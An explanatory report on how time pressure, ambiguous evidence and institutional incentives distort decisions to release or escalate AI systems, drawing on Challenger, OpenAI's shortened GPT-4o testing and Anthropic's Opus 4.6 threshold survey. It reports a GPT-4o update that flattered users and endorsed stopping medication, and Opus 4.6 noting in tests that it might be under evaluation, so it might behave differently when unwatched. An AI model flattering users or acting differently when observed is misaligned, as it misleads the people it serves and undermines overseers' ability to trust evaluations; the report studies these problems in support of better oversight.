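# How human pressure distorts decisions to deploy or escalate AI systems

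## Who decides whether an AI system is deployed, and when is their judgment distorted?

A *deployment decision* is any choice to release an artificial intelligence (AI) system, put it into use, keep it in use, restrict it or withdraw it. Examples include a company choosing whether to sell a model it has trained, a hospital choosing whether its radiologists will use a program that flags suspicious scans, and an employment office choosing whether to keep sorting clients with software it bought years ago. *Escalation* means passing a doubt or an incident to someone with the authority to stop or change the system, inside or outside the organisation. This report covers both because the people who notice a fault often lack the power to act on it.

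Even the largest developers sometimes decide not to release a model. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, which had fallen short of the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

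### A laboratory and a hospital

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the abilities, tests and risks of its large language model Claude Opus 4.6, gives a detailed public account of the model's release. Staff tested the model repeatedly during training, including versions without safety training, and counted the best score that any version reached. Specialist teams for biology and cyber-attack, along with a new group called Takeoff Intel, reported the findings. A separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised their report. The report and the criticism then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results, and the stress testers commented again on the final report. The officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards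 the model needed.

Their question concerned *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic made a *rule-out*, a finding that a model has not reached a threshold, for each of the next thresholds for Opus 4.6. For automated AI research, though, it relied mostly on staff judgment because the model had roughly saturated the benchmark tests.

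Anthropic replaced this policy later the same month. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer and the chief executive still make the final decision, now based on a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The board of directors and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, are told of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer,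 at least one recipient must sit on the board.

OpenAI divides the work similarly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Since the summer of 2026, a model must also pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At both companies, the people who make the final decisions include those who run the business. This does not prove bias, but it means that the people under the most direct commercial pressure also have the authority to act on it.

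A hospital or public agency that buys an AI system usually knows much less about it than the developer does. *Aligning AI Deployment With Human Accountability*, by the behavioural-science consultancy The Decision Lab, describes the typical chain, in which one group builds the model, another buys it, someone else configures it, and a manager who saw only the final stage approves it. Each can assume that somebody else checked the critical step. Suppose a hospital buys a program that moves urgent chest scans to the front of the queue. The vendor tested it on other hospitals' patients, the purchasing office compared prices, the technical staff connected it, and the clinical director signed off. Two months later, a radiologist notices that it misses fractures in elderly patients. To escalate the problem, she must first find out who can switch the program off, and there may be nobody at the hospital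 who can.

Austria's public employment service had an algorithm that grouped jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work and marked people down for being female, older, in poor health or from outside the European Union. The service presented the output as a second opinion for caseworkers. According to The Decision Lab, Austrian regulators pointed out that caseworkers had heavy caseloads and very little time for each person. A caseworker in that position approves the result without properly judging it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which is mainly about military systems, Wood and Rebera (2026) make the general point that a human who must approve each step may still not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, or may be too slow to intervene.

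### A rule to measure decisions against

To say that a decision went wrong, one needs some idea of what going right would look like. A simple rule will do. Release the system if its benefit is greater than the probability of harm multiplied by the cost of that harm:

B > p × H

Suppose releasing a system has a benefit B of 10 and a possible harm H of 200, measured in the same unit. Release breaks even when the probability of harm, p, is 10/200, or 5%. If p is 3%, the expected harm is 6, so release has a net benefit of 4. If p is 8%, the expected harm is 16, so release has a net loss of 6.

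The rule is crude, and there are two fair complaints about it. One is that it treats a small chance of a catastrophe as interchangeable with a certain, moderate loss. Many people reject that trade when the harm is irreversible, and developers' policies partly reflect the objection: under the OpenAI framework, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold stays undeployed until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, whatever the benefit. The other complaint is that p is not a fact of nature. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, on the ground that developers change the odds by how they train, test and restrict their models. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

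Much of this second complaint can be met within the rule, because a decider can compare more than two options. Suppose full release has a benefit of 10 and a 4% chance of harm, for a net gain of 2. Release to a small group of vetted users might have a benefit of only 6 but a 1% chance of harm, for a net gain of 4. The restricted release is then the better choice, although full release would also have passed.

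### Where pressure gets in

A *pressure* is a feature of the decider's situation that pushes them towards one answer without being evidence for it. Judgment is *distorted* if the decision would have been different without the pressure, given the same facts and real costs. People can therefore work under heavy pressure and still decide well. Suppose a team talks itself into lowering its risk estimate from 2% to 1%, but would have released the system at either figure. It has reasoned badly, but the pressure hasn't changed its decision. Pressure is most dangerous when the risk is near the break-even point, where releasing the system and holding it back are equally good, because a small change in the estimate can then change the decision.

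Suppose a system's true probability of harm is 8%, which is high enough that the right decision is to hold it back. Pressure can reverse that decision in four places.

Pressure can distort a decision through the tests people run. A team that drops its slowest test may drop the only one that would have exposed a fault, and then even people who reason soundly will be working from poor evidence. Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in the Opus 4.6 system card. Its staff, under time pressure, used the model to fix problems in the software that was testing it.

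The distortion can be in **the probability estimate**. An evaluator who has seen all the results but would like the answer to be yes estimates the probability at 4%. Estimated expected harm then falls from 16 to 8, and the system passes.

The decision can also go wrong when people miscount the harms. If the decider leaves out harm to people who are not customers, H may drop from 200 to 100. The break-even point then rises from 5% to 10%, and a system with an 8% chance of harm looks acceptable. Conversely, a manager who dreads a scandal may add 100 for damage to his own career, which raises H to 300 and lowers the break-even point to about 3.3%. He will then reject a system with a 4% chance of harm that was worth deploying.

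Finally, a decision can be distorted when **doubts don't reach the decider**. An evaluator may record an 8% risk, while the chief executive sees only a summary that reads "low risk". The chief executive then applies the rule correctly to the wrong number. The Decision Lab's account of the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how a doubt can get lost. State police ran a facial recognition search that picked out the wrong man, and Detroit officers received the match only as a lead. Detectives built a photo line-up around it, a witness chose Williams, and an officer obtained a warrant. Each step made the original error look better supported than it was.

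### When delay has a real cost

Speed is not in itself a distortion, because waiting also causes losses that the decision should count. The system discussed earlier has a 4% chance of causing harm and is worth 2 if the hospital releases it today. Suppose another month of testing would reveal with certainty whether the harm will occur. In 96 cases out of 100, the test finds no problem and the hospital gains 10. In the other 4, the hospital declines the system and gains nothing. The average is 9.6, minus the loss from a month's delay. If patients lose 3 by going without the program, waiting is worth 6.6 and the hospital should wait. If they lose 8, waiting is worth 1.6 and the hospital should release today. Real tests are never certain, so waiting is worth somewhat less in practice.

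Anthropic's delay in November 2026 shows that cost and pressure can be hard to separate. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Six weeks is a lot in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies, a point Mathur also attributes to Amodei in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A lost lead is a real cost and a legitimate reason to hurry. But Anthropic had also joined the stock market that month, and investors' expectations are harder to classify as cost or pressure. A falling share price costs shareholders money, but it carries no information about whether a model is safe, so an executive who lets it lower his estimate of p has mistaken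 a financial loss for evidence about safety.

### Five pressures

Five pressures recur in the cases from laboratories, hospitals, transport, defence and public administration, and they fall into four rough groups.

Time pressure and ambiguity are cognitive pressures that affect what people can find out and work out. *Time pressure* means having less time to test, read or discuss than the decision needs. *Ambiguity* means evidence that reasonable people can read either way, or a rule that does not say how to read it. Ambiguity probably distorts decisions by making it easier to accept whichever answer was already convenient, even though unclear evidence does not obviously favor any answer.

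People fear the harm itself, but also blame or defeat by a competitor, and these fears can push in opposite directions within the same meeting. *Institutional deference* is accepting a judgment because of the rank or standing of its source, without checking it. *Reliance* is dependence on a system that makes it hard to question, restrict or switch off. It is related to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong, but an organisation can rely on a system whose faults everybody knows.

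These groups are a way to organize the pressures, not a validated scale. They overlap (a junior engineer's fear of her director involves both emotion and authority), and adding up the pressures in a case would not give a meaningful score.

### Why finished cases mislead

Most of what the public knows about bad deployment decisions comes from cases that ended badly, and people judge such cases poorly.

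*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He didn't tell some readers how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of four possible outcomes had occurred. Readers who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than readers who weren't told one, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known.

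*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described to students a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision higher when the patient lived than when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. When the researchers asked some of the students whether the result should count, they agreed that it should not.

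Under the rule, a hundred organisations that each release a system with a 3% chance of harm all decide correctly. About three of the systems still hurt someone, and investigators then find warnings that look obvious in hindsight. Another hundred organisations that release systems with an 8% chance of harm all decide wrongly, but about 92 of them harm no one and are never investigated. Excessive caution is even harder to detect, because no one can identify the patients a rejected system would have helped. Investigated cases therefore over-represent hasty decisions that ended in harm, and they cannot show how common haste is compared with excessive caution.

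A decision process can be judged separately from its result. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release that model but said the process behind the decision "is breaking down". Such judgments need evidence that does not depend on the outcome. An *early sign* is an observable fact, available before the decision, that indicates a pressure is at work. For example, a test dropped from the schedule with no recorded reason is an early sign, whether or not the system ever hurts anyone.

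## What does time pressure do to testing and to the people who weigh the results?

A team that cuts its testing short to meet a launch date learns less about its system than it could have. A reviewer with an hour for a report that needs a day may misjudge even good evidence. More computers can speed up a test but cannot give the reviewer more time to think, so the two problems need different remedies.

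### Less time, less evidence

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, on average. If testers run it n times and each run is independent of the others, the chance that they see at least one failure is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Testers have a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. The report may contain the words "no failure found" in either case. The table shows how a reader's interpretation of those words should change with the number of runs.

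| Runs, all clean | Chance the test would have caught the fault | Highest failure rate the result leaves open | Chance the fault is there anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | about 3% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 0.3% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 95% | about 0.1% | 4.7% |

The third column shows the failure rate that the team can be 95% confident the model is below, which is about 3/n after n clean runs. The last column assumes that, before testing, the team thought the model was equally likely to have this fault or no fault at all. A hundred clean runs barely change that 50% estimate.

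In the earlier example, releasing the system breaks even at a 5% probability of harm. If the fault is certain to cause the harm once many people use the system, the team should hold back after 100 or 1,000 clean runs and release, by a narrow margin, after 3,000. A decider who sees only "no failure found" can't tell these situations apart. Someone who knows that the test covered 100 runs can allow for that, so the bias comes from leaving the number of runs out of the summary, not from the short test itself.

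Small tests can also make a system look worse than it is. About one in ten teams that run this model 100 times will see at least one failure, and they will then estimate a failure rate of at least 1%, ten times the true figure. If they have no time for more runs, they may hold back a system that was worth releasing.

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail about 1,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day. Users will start seeing those failures within minutes of release, whether or not the developer had time to run a test long enough to find them.

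All of this assumes that test runs resemble real use. The radiology program described earlier missed fractures in elderly patients, and a vendor whose test scans included no elderly patients would not have found that flaw in 100 runs or 100,000. Time pressure makes such gaps more likely, because a hurried team tends to reuse the tests it already has.

### Why hurry makes judgment worse

Psychologists call the exchange of accuracy for speed the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. They often model a choice as a running total. Each piece of evidence moves the total towards yes or no, with some noise, and the person decides when it reaches the limit for either answer. If the limits are far apart, the decision is slow, but a few misleading pieces of evidence will rarely settle it. A person in a hurry moves the limits closer together, and so decides sooner but makes more mistakes.

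In this model, a suggestion shifts the starting total. Suppose a reader approves at +10 and rejects at −10, and a favourable recommendation at the top of a report starts him at +3. He needs 7 more points to approve and 13 to reject. If he has ten minutes and narrows those limits to +5 and −5, he needs only 2 points to approve and 8 to reject. The same recommendation now has much more influence on the result.

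People under time pressure also look at less information. In a 1988 study by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, people choosing between gambles under time limits worked faster and were more selective about the information they examined. Under the tightest limits, they also changed their method of choosing.

Time pressure can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The PERFORM Study*, medical residents answered 73.2% of obstetrics and gynaecology scenarios correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under time limits. Shaw and Nave found a similar drop with puzzles designed so that the first answer to come to mind is wrong. People working without help solved 46.9% of them with unlimited time and 32.6% with 30 seconds each.

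### Do hurried people lean more on the machine?

The running-total model predicts that people rely more on AI under time pressure, and many researchers treat this as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026), for example, tested a new measure of reliance on AI by giving coders either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked, with 20 people in each condition. The paper called earlier evidence for the effect "robust", so a good measure was supposed to show more reliance in the one-hour group. The results of individual studies are less consistent.

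In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from an AI program beside each one. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

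The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a common method of DNA sequencing requires. They counted automation bias only when a pathologist who had been right without the program switched to the wrong side of 25% after seeing its wrong estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments, or about 7%, in each condition, with and without the countdown.

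The countdown did appear to make the errors larger. In those 19 cases without the countdown, the pathologists' estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points, compared with 27.8 with it. The researchers did not test this gap for significance because so few cases were left after the filtering. Nobody judged the images twice without the program, so some of the switches may reflect the ordinary inconsistency of estimating a difficult quantity by eye.

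A second result rests on far more data. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each person moved from their first estimate towards the program's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, which is a small difference. At these averages, a pathologist who first said 20% and then saw the program's estimate of 40% would settle on about 29.6% without the countdown and about 30.8% with it.

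The program also helped somewhat under pressure. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the program and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Hurried pathologists with the program were therefore more accurate than unhurried ones without it, even though the program's estimates were badly off for roughly half of the images.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied a lower-stakes task. They had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people can do only slightly better than chance. Each worker answered, saw the verdict of an AI adviser that was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. In the ordinary condition, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In another condition, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the timed condition, workers got the bonus only if they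 answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Time pressure lowered accuracy slightly. Without a time limit, workers took about 30 seconds per review. With a 30-second limit, they took 20, and Haduong and Smith concluded that they rushed. When workers risked losing money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer but were no more accurate overall.

Haduong and Smith also concluded that hurried workers leaned more on the AI, and one worker wrote that they "ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". The data only partly support that conclusion. The study measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resisted incorrect advice. A worker who always copied the AI would do better on the first measure and worse on the second. Among workers who saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict, both measures fell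 under time pressure, which means they became worse at telling good advice from bad rather than just trusting the AI too much.

Shaw and Nave's experiment supports this. They gave 485 people seven puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to give right answers to some and confident wrong answers to others. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% of the time with 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed its right answers 80.3% of the time without a limit and 67.4% with one. Time pressure lowered their accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but it didn't increase their trust in the chatbot, which was already very high.

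In *Split-Second Decisions*, the experiment closest to a life-or-death decision, military cadets and officers played drone operators who had to decide whether to bomb a position, sometimes with obviously wrong advice from an AI system. The advice made them more likely to choose wrongly, but a tighter time limit did not increase this effect. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, which appears to concern the same task, gives the limits as 15 seconds and 4 seconds. Fifteen seconds is little time to decide whether to bomb someone, so the experiment may have compared hurried people with very hurried people.

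Two student theses also found little effect from time pressure. In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a time limit had no significant effect on how often people took advice from either source. In *Under Pressure*, Van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes with AI advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, people tended to go against the poor advice. Under time pressure they stopped doing so, but their reliance on the good advice did not increase.

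There is strong evidence that hurry makes people less accurate, but only weak and mixed evidence that it makes them defer to a machine more often. Where studies find an effect on reliance, it is modest. People may lose some of their suspicion of bad advice, or move their estimates a little further towards a number they are shown.

### From a countdown to a release decision

Most of these tasks last seconds, while a company takes days or weeks to decide whether to release a model. The participants also worked alone, without the chance to argue that a release committee has. The experimenters knew the right answer, which nobody knows on the day of a release. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a clinician's time pressure usually comes from having many cases to get through, which a countdown on a single case does not reproduce very well.

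The experiments much more closely resemble the work of the Austrian caseworker, who made the same kind of quick judgment again and again, or of a radiologist with a full list of scans. The laboratory results are fairly direct evidence of how such people will handle a system that someone else chose to deploy.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the accountability of the person deciding. A chief executive is far more accountable than an online worker who stands to lose 50 cents. But a release committee also starts from a suggestion, either the recommendation in the draft report or the date the marketing department has already chosen. A committee short of time will probably stay closer to that suggestion, but no experiment with real release committees has tested this.

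The rushing that Haduong and Smith observed may matter more. If a deadline makes people stop before their time is up, a manager can't assume that a team given two weeks will test for two weeks. This is also only plausible, but a team could easily check it from the dates on its test records.

Whether a hurried committee errs toward releasing a system or delaying it depends on what happens if the committee does nothing. If a launch is already scheduled, a lack of evidence lets the release go ahead. At a regulator or hospital board where a system can't be used without approval, the same lack of evidence delays a system that might have helped people.

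### The shortened tests at OpenAI

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to speed through a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks to meet the May launch date that the company's leaders had set for GPT-4o. The Post relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the company compressed the tests into one week, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the team responsible for the tests also described the timing as "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*.

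An OpenAI spokesman conceded that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

Most attention went to the launch party in the headline, to which OpenAI invited staff before testing started. The party is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies plan launches in advance and can postpone a party. It matters more whether anyone on the safety team could have moved the date if a test had gone badly, and the reports don't establish this. They do show that leaders set the date before there were any results, so testers had one week to find a reason to stop a launch already under way.

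Nobody outside the company can say whether a longer test would have changed the decision to release GPT-4o, so none of this proves that the decision was distorted.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One current tester called this "reckless" and said the company should be growing more cautious. The Financial Times's sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

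The comparison with GPT-4 is not entirely fair. GPT-4 was a large step beyond anything OpenAI had released before, and a model that differs only a little from its predecessor needs less new testing. Developers also test earlier versions during training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, so the last few days before a release may be only a small part of the testing. But the tester's complaint was about the tests themselves. Some researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons, and earlier testing of other kinds would not make up for that.

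### Can automated tests make up the time?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automated tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the company's Preparedness Framework, published the same month. The framework likewise argues that a growing set of automated tests lets the company keep up with more frequent releases.

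More computing power can make up for a short test window when the failure is a rare fault that could appear in any run. If a test run takes ten minutes, 3,000 runs take 500 hours, or about three weeks, on one machine and ten hours on 50 machines. For a company with many machines, the length of the test window is therefore a poor guide to the number of runs. A developer that ran 3,000 tests in a day has better evidence about a one-in-1,000 fault than one that ran 100 over six months.

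Somebody still has to recognise the failures. If a person needs five minutes to read each run, 3,000 runs take 250 hours, or six weeks of work for one reader, so developers have another program do the reading. If that program misses half of the failures at random, the chance of catching the fault in 3,000 runs falls from 95% to 78%, and doubling the number of runs restores it. If the program misses every failure of a certain type, more runs will not reveal them. A team in a hurry is less able to find out which kind of program it has, and it may also take the shortcut that Anthropic's staff took when they had Opus 4.6 repair its own testing software.

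Automated tests also check only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Finding a new danger takes longer, because the tester uses each result to decide what to try next. If a tester needs to run nine two-day experiments in a row, the work takes eighteen days no matter how many machines are available. The Financial Times quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into the work. This is one anonymous recollection about a model from 2023, but it describes the kind of discovery that a week of automated tests would miss.

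OpenAI partly concedes this in its own framework, which keeps "deep dives", in which experts examine a model at length, to check that the automated tests measure what the company intends. A short testing window is therefore defensible for known failures that a program can reliably detect, but not for others. Whether OpenAI's windows in 2025 were long enough depends on how much of the expert work fitted inside them, which the company did not address in its reply.

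### Outside evaluators have the least time

Developers can begin testing during training, but outside evaluators usually have to wait for a nearly finished version, and by then the launch may be close. Outside evaluators also have fewer machines and know less about how the developer built the model, so automation helps them less.

In April 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published its results for OpenAI's o3. It cautioned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple software to help it act, so more effort might have brought out stronger abilities. A shortage of time biases such measurements downward, because testers who have not found the best way to get a model to perform a task will underestimate its ability and are very unlikely to overestimate it.

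According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive the people who use them, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's release on 5 February 2026. In the first tests, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. A model that behaves well when it does this may behave differently elsewhere, so good results would have meant little. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but it judged that it could not learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments. Anyone who read only that an outside group had found nothing flagrant would have given the tests far more weight than Apollo did.

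## How do people decide when the evidence is ambiguous?

With more time, Apollo Research might have reached a firmer view of Claude Opus 4.6. Some evidence, though, stays unclear however long people study it. The outcome then depends on the default, the choice that stands when the evidence can't settle the question.

The system from the earlier examples is worth releasing if its probability of harm is below 5%. Suppose a team's best estimate is 4%, but its tests can't exclude anything between 2% and 8%. If the team may release only systems it has shown to be safe, it must hold this one back, because the probability could be as high as 8%. If it must release every system it has not shown to be dangerous, it must release this one, because the probability could be as low as 2%. On the best estimate, releasing is better by 2. If the best estimate were 6% and the range 3% to 10%, the two rules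 would again lead to opposite decisions, but holding back would be better by 2.

So neither default is right for every case. People distort a decision when they switch defaults to get the answer they want.

### The launch of Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was far colder than the 53°F (12°C) of the coldest earlier launch, and the rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints sealed more slowly in the cold. NASA managers attacked the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

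A contractor normally had to show that its part was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that at the pre-launch meeting, the engineers instead had to prove that the launch was unsafe. They couldn't, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold. That lack of data would normally have been a reason to wait, but here it allowed the launch to go ahead.

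The evidence was also clearer than it looked that night. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, which had launched in both warm and cool weather. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every launch below that temperature.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why NASA and Thiokol kept flying despite seal damage, a process she called the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers first found gas damage to a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They studied it and concluded that the remaining margin and a backup ring made it acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the damage look more like ordinary wear, and engineers compared the next case with the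 previous one instead of with the original design. Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, but the standard they applied had drifted.

The space shuttle's safe returns before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence that it was safe. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the first 24 would still all have returned safely 38% of the time. Many anomalies are harmless, and an organisation can reasonably accept one that it has investigated and understood, but it goes wrong when it relaxes a standard only because nothing bad has happened yet.

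### Good numbers and a bad feeling: GPT-4o

At the launch meeting, Boisjoly could not quantify his worry, and he testified that he knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness". OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it had to decide whether to act on good test results or its own experts' unease.

OpenAI had prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on offline evaluations, in which staff run a model on prepared questions. It also did well in an *A/B test*, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with reactions to the old one. Specialists at OpenAI also spend time using each new model, in what staff call "vibe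 checks", and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off.

The fault was *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. The hands-on testers had not specifically mentioned it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected users' reports from those days, including one that ChatGPT had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking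 medication.

The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the vibe checks. The A/B test was especially weak evidence because people tend to like being flattered. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had put the chance of serious sycophancy at 10% before testing, and that users like a good update 80% of the time and a flattering one 90% of the time. A favourable A/B test would then raise that chance slightly, to 11%, so it should not have reassured anyone.

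Suppose that the expert testers call 60% of flattering models "slightly off", but only 15% of good ones. Their complaint then raises the probability that the model is flattering from 11% to 33%, so their vague impression is much stronger evidence than the measurement. This depends on how often testers complain about good models. If they also call 60% of good models slightly off, the complaint leaves the probability at 11%, and OpenAI was right to ignore it.

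OpenAI's account does not give that rate. The company also wrote it after it knew the outcome, when "slightly off" had come to read like a warning. The Gurkha experiment showed the same hindsight problem. Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed who approved the update or what score it needed to pass. It is therefore hard to judge how bad the decision was when OpenAI made it.

The company's procedure gave more weight to test results than to testers' impressions, though. Its safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, could block a launch. Tests for behaviour such as deception were used more to track progress. A tester's feeling that something was wrong could not formally block a launch.

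OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to change the procedure. It said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and when the A/B test looks good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some models before release.

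According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### A vague threshold: Claude Opus 4.6

People can honestly read unclear evidence in their own favour. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of students the same documents from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair took the motorcyclist's side and the other took the driver's. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy.

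When students learned their side before reading the documents, those on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,600 more than their opponents, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When students learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The experimenters changed only whether students knew, while reading the evidence, which side they wanted it to support.

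The participants were students arguing over a fictional stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a company. But the staff of an AI developer know which side they are on before the test results arrive, and the thresholds they apply leave room for interpretation.

One of Anthropic's thresholds for Opus 4.6 was being able to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. The model had saturated benchmarks including one that measures how much a model can speed up a piece of software. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental supporting software and 190-fold with standard supporting software. A score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks would have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold, but it scored 0.61.

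Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether, within three months, better supporting software and tools would make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them thought so, but it still called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described itself as being in a "gray zone".

The result became "none" only after Anthropic followed up on the first answers. At first, eleven people answered that replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely with three months' work, and two that it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, so Anthropic contacted all five. It concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

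thezvi's comment on going ahead on the strength of a staff survey was "Yikes." METR, which reviewed the Risk Report that Anthropic based on the same survey, gave more detailed objections. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most serious one concerns the answers on offer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been none out of 16.

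METR also criticised the wording. The survey's title mentioned the higher safety level at stake, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose four of 16 people really think the threshold is within reach, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. One of the four wrongly answers no and three of the other 12 wrongly answer yes, giving six yeses. If the company then talks to those six, three correct themselves and the count falls to three, one below the true number, because nobody checks with the person who wrongly said no.

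METR treated this as a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected more strongly to the final count, because Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no even though that person had never directly answered the question.

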